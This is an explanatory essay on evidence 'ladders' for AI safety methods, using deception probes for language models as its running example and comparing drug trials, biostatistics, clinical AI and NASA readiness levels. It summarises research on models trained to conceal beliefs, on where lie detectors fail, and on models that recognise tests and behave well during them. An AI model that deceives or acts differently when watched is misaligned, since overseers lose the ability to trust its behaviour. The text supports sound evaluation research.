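# Promotion ladders for AI safety methods: how a technique moves from screening results to external validation

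## What is a promotion ladder, and why would a safety method need one?

A promotion ladder is an ordered set of evidence levels that a technique must pass through before people rely on it, with stated criteria for moving from each level to the next. New drugs go through a similar process. A compound that kills cancer cells in a dish may be tested in animals, and only much later in patients. In AI safety, the ladder applies to safety methods, which are techniques meant to make an AI system safer or help people detect that it is unsafe. Examples include training procedures, filters on a model's output and tools for auditing a model. Researchers often publish such methods with one impressive number, and a ladder helps people decide how much they can conclude from it.

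The idea has no settled name. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) has an "evidence ladder", *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) has a "validation ladder" for AI systems that analyse brain scans, and *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) has a "claim ladder". *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes the Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment (ECAISA), which sorts claims into tiers by what depends on them. Other writers borrow "readiness levels" from engineering or "phases" from medicine. All these schemes tie the strongest claim somebody may make to the evidence they have. In the brain-scan scheme, for example, a result with no support from an outside dataset stops at the fourth of six levels, and nobody may call it externally validated.

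Some people who propose levels would resist the word "promotion". In *Position*, a paper about research on human-like misbehaviour in AI models, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that the evidence a study needs depends on what it claims. They offer their levels as a shared vocabulary and explicitly not as a gatekeeping device. A method that moves up a level also still needs the evidence from lower levels. As the software survey points out, a large controlled benchmark can compare two systems more precisely than a small real-world deployment can, although the deployment is better evidence about the real world.

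### One invented probe

Suppose a team builds a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's activations (the numbers the model computes while producing its output). The team has one model, Model A, answer each of 1,000 factual questions twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to lie, and trains the probe to tell the two sets of answers apart. On questions held back from training, the probe reaches an AUROC of 0.98. AUROC is the probability that a randomly picked deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly picked honest one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

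The probe and its score are made up, but this way of training probes is common. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes such pairs of instructions as the standard training data for deception probes. Kumar (2026) used the same method in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* and got AUROCs of 0.998 or more on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model.

The 0.98 is a screening result, a quick first number for picking which ideas deserve more work. The team probably tried the probe at every layer of the model and kept the best one, which raises the score a little. In a confirmatory test, the team fixes everything beforehand (the layer, the score at which the probe raises a flag, and the figure that will count as success) and then runs the probe on data or models that played no part in development. Studies vary in how cleanly they separate these two stages. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026),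 a study of how test conditions change a model's measured safety, began with exploratory runs of 50 cases per condition and then preregistered its main phase. The paper acknowledges that the later results are less novel as predictions because the early runs had shaped the hypotheses.

Each level of a ladder is a rung, which consists of a test and the strongest claim that passing it permits. The invented probe has passed a test on held-back questions, which permits only the claim that its scores separate answers given under the two instructions on Model A, with questions like these. The gate between two rungs is the decision to promote the method, hold it where it is, or stop. If the probe scored 0.70 in a confirmatory test on a second dataset, it would be sensible to hold the probe until somebody could explain the result.

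In research methodology, internal validity is the degree to which a study shows that the method caused the measured effect in the setting studied. For a lie detector, this means showing that the lie itself raised the score, rather than something that accompanied the lie. External validity is the degree to which the effect holds elsewhere, such as with other models, other kinds of lie or other users. External validation checks this by testing the finished probe, unchanged, in conditions or by people independent of those that produced it. One example is Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection competition that *The Geometry of Lies* uses as its external test. The competition ranks detectors by their average AUROC over ten held-out datasets.

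### What a score of 0.98 leaves unknown

Quite a lot, and research on real probes gives some idea of how much each gap can matter.

- What the probe responds to. In the training data every lie comes with an instruction to lie, so the probe may have learned to recognise the instruction. Kumar found that in 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive examples the model had answered correctly anyway. The probe flagged these as readily as the real lies (AUROC 0.999 against 0.998 on the 4-billion-parameter model). That is a problem of internal validity, and more data of the same kind would not have exposed it.
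- Whether it catches other kinds of lie. On Kumar's largest model, a probe trained on instructed lies about facts scored 0.460 on role-played deception and 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's own estimated belief. A score that far below 0.5 means the probe mostly ranked the lies as the more honest answers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that existing probes also miss sycophantic lies, the kind that please the user.
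- Whether it works on another model, or on Model A in another tone of voice. When Kumar told the largest model to answer like a pirate, a robot, a poet and so on, the average AUROC over eight styles was 0.485.
- Whether it catches lies that nobody asked for. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to conceal a hidden belief or habit. Detectors that read activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (the average of their hit rates on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies. On the trained liars this fell to 0.50–0.65, where 0.50 is guessing.
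- Whether the labels are right. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, in which case it is wrong but not lying. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven families of models that other teams had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said.
- How many false alarms it would raise. AUROC does not fix a threshold. A probe that flags 1% of honest answers produces 10,000 false alarms per million, and thresholds are easy to get wrong. Cooney and colleagues re-ran a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had published in 2025 and found a discrepancy in the released calibration code. After correction, the share of deceptive answers it caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from at least 96% to 73.2%.
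- Whether it survives an adaptive test, one whose designer knows the method and tries to make it fail.

The invented probe may still be good, and some of the weaknesses have remedies. When Kumar added four of the eight styles to the training data, the probe for the largest model averaged 0.983 on the four styles left out of training. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trains probes on 28 families of falsehoods and reports that they detect sabotage effectively. But a good first score does not show whether a probe will hold up in later tests.

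von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, supply the clearest case. They had models answer factual questions either as a helpful assistant or in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and asked whether eight earlier probes could pick out the falsehoods. On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the probe from Cooney's team scored 0.901 and one by Cundy and Gleave scored 0.906. Nobody could have chosen between them on that basis. But the true answers all came with the assistant's prompt and the false ones with the flat-earther's, so a probe could succeed by reading the prompt. With both kinds of answer placed under the same role-play prompt, the scores were 0.328 and 0.901.

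In the next, harder test of Cundy and Gleave's probe, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it. The probe scored 0.032, which suggests that it had largely been tracking obedience to instructions. All eight earlier probes failed at least one of three such tests. Von Klinski and colleagues also built a probe that passes all three, but they designed its training data with those confounders in mind, and they expect that other confounders remain undiscovered.

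### Methods, models and audits

People in AI safety use several similar-looking scales that grade different things and are easy to confuse. A promotion ladder grades the evidence for a claim about a method. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels are based on thresholds for a model's dangerous capabilities, which set conditions on its deployment. Audit scales, such as the AI Assurance Levels, grade how thoroughly an outsider has examined a developer.

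Ratings on the three scales can differ completely. Model A might be capable enough to need strict safeguards, and its developer might have undergone a thorough audit, while the only evidence for the probe that monitors Model A for deception is a screening result. The auditors could truthfully confirm that the probe runs on every answer, but the audit grade does not cover whether the probe works unless somebody tested that. Navaie makes the same point about organisational standards: a company could comply fully with the main American, international and European frameworks for managing AI risk and still produce research that scores poorly under ECAISA. The scales are still related, because the more dangerous a model is, the more it matters that the methods guarding it have moved up the ladder.

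A smaller confusion in grading evidence is between how direct the evidence is and what level of outcome it concerns. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of AI systems that predict how their surroundings will behave, keeps the two separate. A study can examine exactly the right system and show only that something is wrong inside it, without showing how the problem affects the system's decisions. In the invented probe example, the team studied Model A directly, but nobody yet knows whether acting on the probe's flags would prevent any harm.

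### Absence and the worst case

One good demonstration may be enough to show that a model can do something, but showing that it will not do something requires a claim about all the inputs that nobody tried. Navaie treats this as the first of two differences between safety research and mainstream AI research, and it applies to detectors as much as to models. The 0.98 supports a modest version of "The probe can detect lies", which is a claim of presence, but it is hardly evidence for "The probe stayed silent, so Model A is not lying", which is a claim of absence.

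Cooney and colleagues similarly distinguish a weak hope from a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can be one auditing tool among many, for which a moderate signal is enough. The strong hope is that it can support statements such as "this model does not believe it has that goal" with a probability of at least 95%. They think current methods are well short of the strong hope, but that the weak hope is still plausible. The same probe could therefore be ready for the first use and far from ready for the second, which is a reason to assign rungs to claims and not just to methods.

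Navaie's other difference is that mainstream research reports average performance, where a 99.9% success rate sounds excellent, while a safety claim has to deal with the remaining 0.1%. Ordinary tests also tend to miss rare failures. If Model A told a serious lie once in 10,000 answers, a random sample of 1,000 answers would contain no such lie about 90% of the time (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905), so the probe could pass without being tested on the kind of lie it is meant to detect.

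A study can handle one of these difficulties and neglect the other, for example by testing for hazardous behaviour, as it should, but reporting only the model's average performance under attack. Unlike an aircraft part, a capable model may also recognise a test and behave well while it lasts, so a clean pass is weaker evidence than it seems.

Navaie does not claim that grading the evidence will certify anything as safe, because no finite set of tests can cover everything a general-purpose system might encounter. The paper compares this grading to clinical trials, which also cannot cover every patient but still make claims about treatments easier to check and contest. The evidence should be more stringent when a false claim would allow more severe harm.

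### How often alignment papers get an outside check

Navaie has begun to measure how far published work falls short of this. The preregistered plan is for two coders to score each paper in a stratified random sample of at least 30 alignment papers on five yes-or-no markers. So far there is a pilot of ten papers: four on reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its answers), three on red-teaming and safety evaluation, two on the internal mechanisms of models, and one on robustness.

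| Marker | Papers that meet it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 40% | 16.8–68.7% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 10% | 1.8–40.4% |
| Independent verification | 0% | 0–27.8% |
| Explicit residual risk or uncertainty | 90% | 59.6–98.2% |
| Complete reporting | 10% | 1.8–40.4% |

None of the ten papers cites an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside red-team study of its central claim. But a sample this small might include no independently verified papers even if a quarter of the field had been verified. The pilot uses the Wilson method, which gives an upper limit of *z*²/(*n* + *z*²) for zero hits in *n* papers. With *z* = 1.96 and ten papers, the limit is 3.84/13.84, or 27.8%.

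The 40% is less encouraging than it looks, because the four papers behind it are the ones on red-teaming and robustness, where adversarial testing is the subject. The other six reported no worst-case results. The 90% counts every paper with any substantive discussion of limitations, which is a deliberately low bar.

Navaie coded all ten papers alone, so there is no measure of whether a second reader would agree, and the central finding supports a code that the same paper proposes. The fuller study is still in progress. The verification marker counts only what a paper cites, and a paper can rarely cite a check that happens after it comes out. Cooney's team, von Klinski's team, and Gupta and colleagues have all since retested probes from Goldowsky-Dill's 2025 paper, but a coder with only that paper would not see those retests. The zero is therefore better evidence that alignment results reach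 their readers unchecked than that nobody ever checks them.

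## How does medicine move a treatment or a method from promise to proof?

None of the ten alignment papers in Navaie's pilot cited an outside check of its main result. A drug company, by contrast, must gather evidence in a fixed order of stages and have a regulator accept it before selling a new medicine. Medical researchers have also developed ways to grade statistical methods, whole bodies of evidence and AI tools, and some of these suit a safety method better than the drug trial does.

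### The stages of drug testing

Researchers first study a drug in the laboratory, then test it in people in four phases. In the table, the descriptions of what the early stages test come from *Phase 0 trials/ Intra-Target-Microdosing (ITM) and the lung*, and the rough sizes of phases II and IV come from *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials* (Anbil and Khot, 2026).

| Stage | Main question | Who or what takes part | What permits the next step |
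|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | Does the compound do something useful, and is it safe enough to try in a person? | Cells, lab-grown tissue, animals | Enough evidence of safety and promise to justify a first human dose |
| Phase I | What dose can people tolerate? | A small group, generally healthy volunteers | A tolerable dose |
| Phase II | Does the drug seem to work against the disease? | Up to hundreds of patients | Signs of benefit that justify a large trial |
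| Phase III | Does it work better than a placebo or the usual treatment? | Larger groups of patients | A regulator's approval |
| Phase IV | What happens in ordinary use over a long time? | Thousands of users | None, though a regulator may add warnings or withdraw the drug |

Each stage of drug testing measures something different, so passing one is little evidence that a drug will pass the next. For example, a drug can be harmless but have no benefit. Decisions to advance a drug are also partly business decisions. A company may drop a drug that met all its goals in phase II because it no longer expects to make money from it.

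### How many drugs get through

In *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, Wong, Siah and Lo (2018) tracked drugs through trials that ran between 2000 and 2015. They treated each pairing of a drug with a disease as a separate programme and counted a phase as a success if the programme moved on. Among programmes with industry sponsors, 66.4% moved from phase I to phase II, 58.3% from phase II to phase III, and 59.0% from phase III to approval. Overall, 13.8% of the programmes that entered phase I ended in approval. The figure was 3.4% for cancer drugs and 33.4% for vaccines against infectious diseases.

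Multiplying the three phase rates gives 22.8%, well above the overall rate of 13.8%. The gap comes from programmes that were still running when the data ended. A drug still in phase III counts as having passed phases I and II, but it is left out of the overall rate because its approval is not yet decided.

By other counts, phase II is much harder to pass. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* cites an industry analysis of 2006–2015 in which 30.7% of candidates got past phase II, the lowest rate of any phase. For 2014–2023, Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) gives success rates of 28% for phase II and 6.7% overall.

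Much of the disagreement may come from how people handle missing records. When Wong and colleagues found a drug in phase III with no recorded phase II trial, they assumed it had passed phase II. This assumption is reasonable, but it can only add successes, because a drug that failed an unrecorded phase II trial never turns up in phase III. When they counted only the transitions they could observe, the phase II success rate in the same data fell to 38.2%. Anyone who publishes promotion rates for safety methods will face the same problem, since failed methods often leave no record either.

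Phase II stops so many candidates because it is usually the first real test of the idea behind the drug. Phase I mostly tests whether the molecule is toxic and how the body absorbs it and gets rid of it. In phase II, researchers find out whether, for example, blocking a certain protein helps people with the disease, and if it doesn't, the drug fails even if the molecule is well made.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* reports that about 80–90% of drugs discovered with AI passed phase I, well above the historical average, but only about 40% passed phase II, roughly the usual rate. AI seems to have helped chemists design safer molecules without helping them choose better targets. The sample is small, though. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* also reports an objection from Bender and colleagues that most of these programmes work on well-understood biology and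 chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. If so, even the phase I advantage may owe little to AI.

Treatments that succeed in phase II often fail in phase III. *Can adaptive clinical trials help to solve the productivity crisis* cites a review of 640 phase III trials of new treatments, of which 54% failed. Inadequate efficacy caused 57% of the failures. So roughly three in ten of these treatments reached the largest and most expensive trials and then did not work well enough.

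### Exploratory and confirmatory animal studies

The losses before phase I are larger still. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026) followed up 1,257 studies from 1990–2010 that tested treatments for acute injuries in small animals, mostly rats and mice. One study in five led to a human trial. Of 83 drugs that had reached human trials and had a known outcome, only three (3.6%) won approval as new treatments for the injury that the animal studies had modelled. Another 29 had approval for a different condition, and 15 had definitely failed. Since all 83 had already reached human trials, the success rate among all treatments that looked promising in animals must be lower than 3.6%.

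Many of the animal studies were also weak. Only 18% clearly assigned animals to treatment at random, and only 34% clearly hid which animals had been treated from the people measuring the results. Most of the others did not report enough detail to judge.

In 2014 Jonathan Kimmelman, Jeffrey Mogil and Ulrich Dirnagl argued in *PLOS Biology* that preclinical researchers should stop mixing exploratory and confirmatory research. In exploratory research, they search a large field of possible treatments and build a theory of how the disease works. These studies can be small, and researchers can change the design as they learn, because missing a good candidate at this stage may be worse than spending some time on a bad one. In confirmatory research, they take a few candidates and try to show a strong, repeatable effect in a relevant animal model, with the hypothesis, sample size and analysis fixed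 in advance.

Kimmelman and his co-authors objected to the common practice of using an exploratory study to support a claim that needs a confirmatory one. They accepted loose exploratory work in itself, but wanted more confirmatory studies and separate standards for the two kinds. Moving from an exploratory study to a confirmatory one is almost exactly the step from a screening result to a confirmatory test. The team with the invented probe was exploring when it tried every layer of Model A, and the problem began only when somebody quoted the 0.98 as proof.

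It is less clear how much this would improve the odds in human trials, because a confirmatory study in mice only confirms a result in mice. Entwistle and colleagues conclude that small rodents have shown limited ability to predict what works in people, but their data cannot separate the limits of the animals from the flaws in the studies. Better randomisation would fix the flaws in the studies (internal validity) but not the limits of the animals (external validity). Instructed lies are a convenient stand-in for unprompted ones, much as mice are for people.

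### Four phases for a statistical method

*Phases of methodological research in biostatistics* (Heinze, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2022) adapts the phases of clinical trials to new statistical methods. This ladder is probably the closest medical model for AI safety, because people apply statistical methods to new problems, as they do training procedures or recipes for building probes, and the first evidence for such methods usually comes from their inventors.

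A method's inventors have reasons to make it look good. Funders and journals favour new methods, and a team that designs its own simulated data can easily choose conditions under which its method performs best. Heinze and colleagues call this inventor bias, and they think it leaves analysts with many methods, few of which have enough evidence to support practical use.

One of their examples is Firth's correction to logistic regression, a standard technique for estimating how factors affect a yes-or-no outcome. Ordinary logistic regression fails when a factor perfectly predicts the outcome. If every patient who took a drug survived and everyone else died, the estimated effect of the drug is infinite. Firth's correction keeps the estimate finite, and it has gone through all four phases.

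In phase I, researchers use proofs and logical argument to show that a method is valid in theory and could improve on existing ones. David Firth did this in 1993 for a method of reducing the bias of a broad family of estimates. In phase II, researchers test the method on a limited set of simulations or a few real datasets, after which others may use it with caution. Heinze and Schemper did this in 2002, when they proposed Firth's correction as a solution to the problem of perfect splits.

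In Phase III, researchers test a method in a wide range of realistic settings and, where possible, compare it fairly with rival methods. They have to find out which assumptions matter and which an analyst can safely break. If the method passes, they can claim that it is safe to use in many situations. For Firth's correction, the examples are a 2016 study of how much data logistic regression needs and a 2017 study of how the correction performs when the outcome is rare.

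By phase IV, people have enough experience with a method to know when to prefer it and when to avoid it. Studies at this stage may review how analysts have used the method, offer checks for broken assumptions, or look for "breakdown scenarios", which Heinze and colleagues compare to the long-term side effects of a drug. The phase IV example for Firth's correction is a 2018 paper on the causes and consequences of perfect splits and ways to control them.

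That took 25 years. Their other example, multiple imputation, took 31 years, from 1978 to 2009. This method fills in missing data several times with plausible values and combines the results. They chose both examples partly because they work on these methods, and Heinze co-wrote three of the five papers listed for Firth's correction, so even these model cases did not depend entirely on outsiders.

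In a pilot study, Heinze and colleagues classified papers from one volume of each of four biostatistics journals. Phase I papers were the most common in *Biometrika* and phase II papers in the other three, and only a few papers reached phase IV. The researchers blame this on incentives, since reviewers often dismiss a careful comparison as "yet another simulation study". They recommend publishing a protocol in advance and having different people generate the data, analyse it and score the results. They also want journals to publish failures at every phase, as long as the paper explains why the method failed.

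A method can move back down this ladder. If somebody modifies it to fix a breakdown, the new version may have to repeat phase III. If that version turns out to suit only a narrow setting, it stays in phase II.

On this scale the hypothetical probe is in phase II at best. Von Klinski's team was looking for situations where methods fail, and the methods it studied had never gone through a proper phase III. Heinze and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers frequently publish cases where a method fails, while biostatisticians rarely do, so AI research may have an advantage here.

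The scheme is still preliminary. It sets no numerical threshold for promotion, and the authors think the field needs a formal process to agree on definitions before people can sort studies into phases consistently. They offer no evidence that labelling the phases would lead to better methods.

### GRADE and the quality of a body of evidence

A study's phase describes what kind of study it is, but not how carefully it was done. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system that many medical guideline writers use, addresses this problem. Reviewers collect all the studies of a treatment's effect on one outcome and rate their certainty about the combined result as high, moderate, low or very low.

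Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers do not control who gets the treatment, starts at low. Reviewers can then lower the rating for five reasons:

- flaws in the design or conduct of the studies
- results that disagree without a good explanation
- evidence about different patients, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question
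- too little data to estimate the effect precisely
- signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished.

They can also raise it, mainly for observational evidence, if the effect is very large, if bigger doses produce bigger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect rather than created it.

Suppose three randomised trials find that a drug prevents strokes. The certainty rating starts at high. Reviewers might lower it by one level if nearly all the patients were under 60 and the guideline is for people over 80, and by another if the margin of error includes no benefit. The certainty is then low, even though the trials were phase III. The rating can also differ by outcome, so the evidence on a drug might be rated high for pain relief and very low for a rare side effect.

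Under GRADE, the evidence for deception probes would quickly lose levels because Kumar's results were inconsistent across kinds of lie and because instructed lies are only indirect evidence about unprompted ones. But safety researchers could not simply copy GRADE, because they have no agreed equivalent of the randomised trial to set the starting level, and many of the deductions are judgements on which careful reviewers may differ.

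### How far clinical AI has climbed

Medical researchers already use ladders to grade AI tools. *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (Ghimire, Chari and colleagues, 2026) reviews 1,063 studies of models that predict, for example, tumour subtype or the risk of complications after surgery, and places each study on a six-level scale of progress towards clinical use.

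| Level | What the study reached | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Development only | 679 | 63.9% |
| T1 | Validation on data from elsewhere or from a later period | 332 | 31.2% |
| T2 | Release of a usable tool, such as a web application | 34 | 3.2% |
| T3 | Evaluation of the model on new patients in a clinical setting | 15 | 1.4% |
| T4 | A study of the tool's impact or its introduction into practice | 0 | 0% |
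| T5 | Regulatory clearance or documented routine use | 3 | 0.3% |

Three studies reported clearance or routine use, but none reported a tool's effect on patients or hospital work. This is possible because the scale mixes evidence with adoption. Putting a model on a website (T2) makes it easier to test but adds no evidence that it works, and regulatory clearance is only as informative as the evidence the regulator requires. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* describes the wider pattern in its title, and notes that current rules do not require preregistered trials of patient outcomes across a range of sites. A ladder for safety methods should rate evidence and adoption separately, because otherwise a filter could move up just because a company has switched it on.

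In the review, the average AUC (the same measure as AUROC) was 0.86 both across all the studies that reported one and among the 241 with external or temporal validation. Because these averages compare different models, they don't show how much a given model's score changes between an easy test and a hard one. Very few published scores were below 0.70, as one would expect if disappointing results tend to go unpublished. Ghimire and colleagues rated 90% of the studies as having a high risk of bias and none as having a low one. Only two of the 1,063 studies set out purely to validate an existing model.

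Two other schemes follow the trial phases more closely. Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, propose phases 0 to 4. For a tool that warns doctors about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, developers in phase 0 might study what the staff need, check the data and build a prototype. In phase 1 they would choose the score that triggers the alarm and look for ways users might misread it. In phase 2 doctors and nurses would try the tool under controlled conditions, and researchers would measure intermediate results, such as whether decisions follow treatment guidelines more often. Phase 3 would be a large trial comparing the health of patients whose clinicians have the tool with that of patients whose clinicians do not. In phase 4 the hospital would keep watching for a decline in the tool's performance.

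Anbil and Khot summarise a similar framework, published in 2025 by You, Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues. Testing starts on old patient records or in "silent mode", in which the tool makes predictions on current patients that clinicians never see. In phase 2 the tool runs on live data, still largely in the background, while the team sets up monitoring and decides who will act on its output. In phase 3 the team extends the tool to several clinical settings and compares it with current care. Phase 4 is long-term monitoring, with the option of withdrawing the tool.

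Silent mode would suit a safety method well. A company could run a deception probe on real conversations for a month and record its flags without acting on them. The company would learn how often the probe raises flags in ordinary use, with little risk to anyone, but not how staff would respond to the flags or whether their response would prevent harm.

These frameworks are fairly loose about what counts as a pass. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of AI that helps surgeons recognise anatomy during gallbladder operations, is stricter about the order of testing. Developers first freeze the model and test it on data from other places and times. They then run it silently in the operating theatre, carry out small live studies, and finally compare it with normal practice. The evidence has to get stronger as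 the output gets closer to guiding an irreversible cut. The review also warns that better technical scores do not show that the AI reduces bile duct injuries. Major injuries are so rare that a definitive answer will probably require trials at many hospitals with long follow-up.

### A ladder that starts before the first score

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) covers a harder case, reinforcement learning, which trains a system to make a series of decisions that earn a high total reward. In healthcare, the result is a policy, a rule that recommends a treatment for each state of the patient. Researchers usually train these policies on old hospital records because letting a system experiment on patients would be unsafe.

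Two of Zhao's six rungs come before anyone estimates how good the policy is. On the first, formulation, researchers have to justify the decision problem. If the reward is a short hospital stay, for instance, a policy can score well by sending patients home too early. On the second, identification, researchers have to establish whether they can answer the question from the records. The sickest patients often receive different treatment for reasons that the records only partly capture, so a treatment can look harmful because doctors gave it to people who were already dying.

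Estimation is the third rung. Researchers estimate how patients would have fared under the new policy, using records of what happened under the doctors' decisions. In its simplest form, a technique called importance sampling gives each past decision a weight:

weight = probability that the new policy picks this treatment ÷ probability that the doctors picked it

If doctors gave a drug to 1% of similar patients and the new policy would always give it, each patient who received it counts 100 times. The estimate may then depend on a handful of people, even in a database of millions. Zhao recommends reporting results from several estimation methods and treating any disagreement as a finding, while remembering that the methods can all share the same false assumption.

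On the fourth rung, stress testing, researchers vary the reward, the patient groups and the hospital's resources to find where the policy stops being acceptable. The fifth is a prospective study in real clinical work, which may begin in silent mode and end in a randomised trial. The sixth is monitoring for as long as the policy is in use. Zhao also proposes an "evidence card" for each study, which lists the highest rung the study reached, the policies the team rejected and the conditions under which the chosen policy fails.

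Zhao's paper is a single-author narrative review that does not count the studies on each rung, so its claim that most work is stuck on the early rungs is an informed impression. The early rungs are still useful for safety research, because many of the problems with deception probes, such as training examples that were not really lies, were in formulation and identification.

Zhao also separates two kinds of generalisation. A predictive model generalises if it stays accurate on new patients, while a policy must keep working well for patients whose condition it has changed. The more the policy departs from what doctors used to do, the less evidence the old records provide about whether it will work. A safety filter raises a similar problem when people who want to get past it change their behaviour in response.

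### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A drug remains the same compound throughout its trials and for as long as it is on sale. Developers replace AI models often, and a probe that reads one model's activations will generally need retraining for the next. It is then unclear whether the place on the ladder belongs to the trained probe or to the recipe for training it. The trained probe is like a drug, because it is fixed and has its own test results. The recipe is more like a statistical method such as Firth's correction, and the evidence for it has to come from many models. A company that says its new model has "a validated deception probe" may have validated only the recipe, or only the probe for its previous model.

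Park and colleagues acknowledge this problem for AI systems that keep learning, which may need re-evaluation in several phases at once. The surgical review recommends freezing the version before a confirmatory test, but this solves the problem only until the next version.

The length of clinical trials adds to the problem. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites one estimate that the three phases of trials for a cancer drug take 10.8 years and cost $671 million, including the cost of failures. No AI model stays current for that long. But a safety team can often rerun a whole set of automated tests on a new model in days, whereas a drug company cannot repeat phase III for every batch. Every new version of a model could therefore go through the lower rungs routinely. Rungs that involve people, such as a trial with real users or an attack by skilled outsiders, would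 remain slow and expensive.

The second way the comparison with medicine fails is that attackers can study a safety method and work around it. Park and colleagues come close to this point when they compare the decline of an AI tool to antibiotics losing their effect as bacteria become resistant. But bacteria become resistant through mutation and selection, whereas an attacker can read the paper that describes a filter, try a thousand prompts in an evening and post the one that works. Patients in a trial also mostly respond to a drug independently of one another, while every copy of a filter has the same weaknesses. A drug that fails one patient in a thousand keeps failing at about that rate, but a filter that fails on one prompt in a thousand may fail against everyone who knows that prompt.

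Randomisation works very well for estimating an average effect among people like those in the trial, but it does not solve this problem, because the method itself changes how people behave after the trial ends. A larger trial would estimate the effect more precisely, but the effect would still change afterwards. Safety methods therefore need an adaptive test, which the standard drug phases do not include. Zhao's stress tests and the breakdown scenarios of Heinze and colleagues are the nearest equivalents, although neither assumes an opponent who is trying to win.

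Other parts of the trial model carry over to AI safety with little change. Settling the claim and the analysis before a confirmatory test guards against wishful thinking about a probe as well as a drug. So does a comparison with the best existing alternative. A new probe should have to beat a simple baseline, such as asking a second model to read the transcript, just as a new drug has to compete with the usual treatment. Limiting exposure at first makes sense for any method that might do harm, such as a filter that blocks people from getting medical advice. The difference between an intermediate result and the outcome that matters is as important for a probe as for a surgical tool, because catching more lies in a test does little good if nobody acts on the flags.

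AI safety methods, like drugs, need monitoring after release, and this matters more for a method that faces adversaries than for a drug. However, medicine is still working out how to monitor AI. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, finds that existing frameworks describe how to monitor a tool but not when a warning sign should trigger a formal re-evaluation. A hospital can therefore watch a model's accuracy decline for months without a rule for when to test it again.

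## How do engineering and software release decide that something is ready?

Each phase of a drug trial addresses a new question, whereas aerospace engineers mostly test repeatedly whether a technology works, in conditions closer and closer to real use. Software developers release a change to a few users and watch what happens. Cryptographers publish their designs and invite anyone to try to break them. AI safety can learn from all three practices, but only cryptographers routinely plan for an opponent.

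### NASA's nine levels

NASA uses nine Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs) to describe how far a technology has developed. The table paraphrases the National Academies' *Definitions of Technology Readiness Levels*.

| Level | What engineers have done | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed and reported the basic principles | On paper |
| 2 | Worked out a concept or an application | On paper |
| 3 | Shown by analysis and experiment that the critical function works | Laboratory |
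| 4 | Tested a component or a temporary assembly of parts | Laboratory |
| 5 | Tested a component or assembly under more realistic conditions | Relevant environment |
| 6 | Demonstrated a model or prototype of the system | Relevant environment, on the ground or in space |
| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype of the system | Operational environment |
| 8 | Completed the actual system and qualified it for flight | Tests on the ground and in space |
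| 9 | Operated the system successfully | Real missions |

In a laboratory, engineers choose the conditions and can simulate whatever they lack. John Mankins described the levels in a 1995 NASA white paper, which the National Academies later reprinted. He gives the example of a new control method for aircraft electronics. At level 4, engineers might run it partly on a computer and partly on a bench with real gyroscopes, while simulating the signals from the vehicle. At level 5, the test must be much more realistic, with the basic parts joined to supporting parts that are reasonably close to the real ones.

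A relevant environment reproduces the stresses that matter in use. For a satellite part, this could be a chamber with the vacuum and temperature swings of orbit. An operational environment is the actual setting of use, such as an aircraft, a vehicle or space. The National Academies call the move from level 6 to level 7 a major step up, and it changes both where engineers test and what they test. A representative model is enough at level 6, while level 7 requires a prototype that matches or nearly matches the planned operational system, flown for example in a testbed aircraft.

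Each level also has an exit criterion, the evidence a technology needs to leave it. In NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, the criterion for level 1, the lowest, is a peer-reviewed publication of the research behind the idea. For level 9, it is a record of results from real missions, according to the National Research Council's *Definitions of Technology Readiness Levels* (2008). Many AI safety methods rest on the kind of evidence that is enough to leave level 1.

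The invented deception probe would sit at about level 4, because the team tested a component in the laboratory on simulated inputs, in this case instructed lies. To reach level 5, the team would need to test the probe on realistic conversations, with something like the monitoring system that will feed it. For level 7, the team would have to run a near-final version on live traffic.

Agencies adopted the levels mainly to avoid building a large project around a part that would not be ready in time. The *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from GAO, which audits federal spending for the US Congress, reports that immature technologies have caused delays and cost increases. The agencies' concern with readiness explains why a TRL records how realistic the most advanced successful test was, but not how often the technology failed or how much harm a failure would do.

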